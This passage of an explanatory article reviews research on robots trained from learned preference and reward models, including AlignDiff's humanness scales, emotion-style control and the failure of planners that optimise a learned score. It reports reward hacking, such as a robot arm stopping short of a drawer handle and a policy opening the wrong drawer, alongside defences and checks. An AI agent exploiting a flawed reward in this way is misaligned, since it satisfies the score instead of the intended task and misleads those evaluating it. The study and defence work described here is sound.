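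They also changed the targets three times during an 800-step run. The requested strength for torso height, for example, went from 0.8 to 0.4, then to 0.7, then to 0.35. AlignDiff quickly reached the speeds and heights that the recordings show at those strengths, while the other methods followed the general trend less accurately.

These tests don't use the strength model to grade the robot, but they still rely on the model's scale. If the model labelled recordings at 30 per cent of top speed as 0.5, a robot that was asked for 0.5 and moved at 30 per cent of top speed would count as correct.

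The paper shows these results only as plots. The *PAMoR* paper, which describes the system that sets a humanoid's emotional style, gives numbers for a similar test. The system's two controls are valence (how positive the emotion is) and arousal (how activated it is). Requested and measured values had a rank correlation of 0.95 for both. Raising the requested value by 1 raised measured valence by 1.10 and measured arousal by 0.79, so the robot's arousal changed less than the user asked. Here too the grader had labelled the training data, but this grader is a published formula based on posture and movement, which other researchers can inspect for mistakes.

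### The earlier reward method, noise and fewer labels

On Walker with scripted labels, Dong and colleagues compared AlignDiff with two versions of the reward method by Guan and colleagues. The version that searched a library of policies for an action at every step had an area of 0.293. The version that trained a single policy on the learned reward reached 0.445, and AlignDiff reached 0.621.

The library version did worse than simple goal-conditioned imitation (0.319), so it barely responded to requests. The trained version is a fairer comparison, but it also has a smaller network and doesn't use the grader while acting, so the gap of 0.176 doesn't show how much planning contributes.

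The researchers then mixed random behaviour into Walker's recordings.

| Method | No random behaviour | 20 per cent | 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned imitation | 0.319 | 0.320 | 0.300 |
| Sequence modelling | 0.338 | 0.327 | 0.281 |
| Policy trained on a learned reward | 0.455 | 0.323 | 0.305 |
| AlignDiff | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.384 |

AlignDiff, which Dong and colleagues call the most robust method, scored highest at every level of noise, but its score also fell the most at 50 per cent noise. If an area of about 0.3 means that a policy hardly responds to requests, AlignDiff lost roughly three-quarters of its useful performance at that level. It lost much less at 20 per cent. The test covers random movement in the recordings, not careless answers from annotators.

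The shared grader may also make the loss from using fewer labels look smaller than it is. On Hopper, the measured loss was 16 per cent with 500 scripted labels instead of 10,000. If the strength model trained on 500 labels also graded the result, the extra mistakes it made from having fewer labels wouldn't be counted.

### High scores without the quality

A network that scores humanness by how upright the torso is may be right about nearly all the recorded walks. But if no recording shows a robot sliding forward upright on stiff legs, no label marks that movement as inhuman, and an agent searching for high humanness scores may settle on it.

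Selecting the plan with the highest score makes such mistakes more likely, because a plan can score highest by being good or by being overrated. Suppose a planner scores 256 plans, and the scoring errors are independent of the plans' true quality and have the same standard deviation. On average, half of the best-scoring plan's lead over a typical plan is error. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the quality, nine-tenths of the lead is error.

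AlignDiff is less likely to choose overrated plans because it imitates recordings and picks the plan whose score is nearest the target instead of the highest. But when the target is 0.9, few plans are that strong, so those that score near 0.9 are more likely to be overrated.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri et al. (2025) show mathematically that a reward model with a low error rate on test data can still lead to a poor policy, mainly because optimisation takes the agent to situations that are rare in that data. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point.

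#### A planner that leaves the drawer shut

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this effect in simulated robots. The planner takes a plan from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, generates 256 noisy variations of it and scores each with a network trained on comparisons. It then averages the plans, giving more weight to higher scores, and executes the first action of the averaged plan. Gentle search spreads the weight over many plans, while hard search puts nearly all of it on the best-scoring one.

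In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing which was better, and a network trained on those labels predicted 97 per cent of held-out answers. The imitation policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, and gentle search opened it in all 20. Hard search failed in all 20 runs because the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

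The cause seems to be the 55 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by the true result, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 random pairs didn't change this, but dropping the 55 undecided ones left the drawer shut in every run. The network needed the close comparisons to learn the difference between a hand on the handle and a hand near it. High accuracy that comes mostly from easy pairs would be just as misleading when measuring humanness.

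Accuracy on recorded clips also failed to predict accuracy on the planner's own plans. Another network for the same task, trained on 500 scripted labels, correctly predicted 88 per cent of held-out answers, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the proposals' true value.

Bakshi and Bose derive how much improvement a planner can guarantee when it knows only how widely the scoring errors vary. If $\hat\Delta$ is the improvement that the scores predict and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans, the guaranteed average improvement is

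$$\hat\Delta - \sigma s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of plans and $w_i$ is the weight on plan $i$, and equal weighting gives every plan a weight of 1. Suppose the scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Spreading the weight evenly over the best 64 plans gives a predicted improvement of 1.27 and an $s$ of 1.73, so the guarantee is 0.40. Choosing only the best plan raises the predicted improvement to about 2.8 and $s$ to 16, so the guarantee falls to −5.2. The guarantee describes the worst case, and the usual result may be much better.

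Hard search did help in some tasks. It improved window opening with every number of labels, and it became safe for the drawer task with 2,000 scripted labels. The human labels came from only two people, and most results are averages of ten runs, so the exact figures matter less than the failure itself.

#### Opening the wrong drawer

The same problem can go unnoticed when the success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle of several drawers, using scores from Robometer as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 per cent, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1 per cent. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8 to 24 per cent after training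 with Robometer.

Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Most failures achieved almost nothing and scored very low, so Robometer looked good at telling success from failure overall. But training makes any outcome more common if it scores above the attempts it can replace, and here both successes and wrong-drawer attempts did.

Luo and colleagues turn this into a check to run before training. People or a simulator label the outcomes of the initial policy's attempts, and researchers compare the average score of each bad outcome with that of the attempts it competes with. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of these predictions before training. For Walker, people could pick out the stiff, upright shuffles in a few hundred clips. If those clips scored above average for humanness, training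 for more humanness would probably produce more shuffling.

### Defences

Averaging several networks helps only where their mistakes differ. Bakshi and Bose tested a cautious version that subtracts the networks' disagreement from their average score. With 500 scripted labels, hard search opened the drawer in all 10 runs, but with human labels it did so in only one of 10. Networks trained on the same answers tend to share their mistakes, and in these tests their disagreement understated the real error by a factor of up to 2.8. AlignDiff's average of three networks has the same weakness. *OPRIDE* (2026) also relies on disagreement, giving less weight to future rewards where several estimates of their value differ.

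The planner can instead adjust how hard it searches. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, measured how often the network agreed with the rankings, and used the result to set the strength of the search. With rankings based on the true results, the arm succeeded in every run on the drawer task and a plate-sliding task. It kept 86 to 94 per cent of the imitation policy's performance, so the rule prevented failures but did not improve on imitation.

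The result also depends on who ranks the 100 pairs. When the person whose labels had trained the network also ranked the pairs, the arm opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it succeeded in all 10. One result from two people is weak evidence, but it shows how a mistake can go unnoticed when the same person provides both the labels and the rankings. Correcting for the many pairs that people called ties also raised the successes to 10 of 10.

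Labelling the planner's own behaviour worked best. Bakshi and Bose split 500 labels evenly between recorded clips and clips from the planner. With these labels and the cautious average, hard search opened the drawer in all 10 runs and did better than the imitation policy. For AlignDiff, this would mean asking people to compare walks that the planner generates at various targets, as well as the original recordings.

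Repaired rewards also need testing with longer training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes using comparisons to correct a flawed reward. Longer training on the corrected reward did no harm in two of three environments, but performance eventually got worse in the third, a glucose-monitoring task. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, warn that a reward may work for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new one, so researchers should test it on a new policy too.

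### Judges from outside the system

A scale built only from robot clips can't show how human the best robot walk is. In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings that could provide a reference point. They converted 500 clips of people and 500 of humanoid robots into the same plain body model, so that judges couldn't recognise a robot by its metal shell. Thirty people rated every clip from 0 to 5 for human-likeness, and the researchers excluded five raters as inconsistent with the rest.

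Human walking averaged 3.92 and walking by physical robots 2.61. For running, the averages were 3.73 and 1.47. People scored well below 5, so a robot doesn't need a perfect rating to match them. Adding a few human walks to Walker's comparisons would show where those walks fall on its humanness scale, though judges would need to see a body model that hides Walker's missing arms.

Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict these ratings and suggest using it as a reward. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* reports that common automatic measures of movement don't agree well with human perception, which is a reason to use such networks. But if a network supplies the reward, people or a separately trained network should grade the result.

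*PAMoR* includes a recognition test with twelve raters who had no part in labelling. They watched a humanoid robot perform actions such as waving, walking and punching in eight emotional styles. Each clip appeared beside a neutral version of the same action, and the raters ranked the three emotions that seemed most likely. In the 336 trials of PAMoR's own clips, their first choice matched the requested emotion 38 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. The requested emotion was among their three choices 84.5 per cent of the time, against 37.5 per cent for guessing.

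Most wrong first choices were close to the requested emotion. The eight emotions form a circle, with similar ones next to each other, and wrong first choices were on average 1.5 places away, compared with 2.3 for random wrong answers. In an earlier study, observers recognised emotions acted by people 44 per cent of the time, but that study used different emotions and actions, so this is only a rough comparison.

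PAMoR's raters had to identify the emotion from eight possibilities, which is harder than AlignDiff's task, where evaluators knew which attribute had changed and only had to put three levels in order. PAMoR's 38 per cent therefore isn't a worse result than AlignDiff's 85. PAMoR's test is also better evidence that the controls mean what their names suggest, because a formula labelled the training data and the raters judged the result independently. But the raters only named the emotion and didn't judge its strength, so the test doesn't show whether asking for half as much arousal produces a result that looks half as strong.
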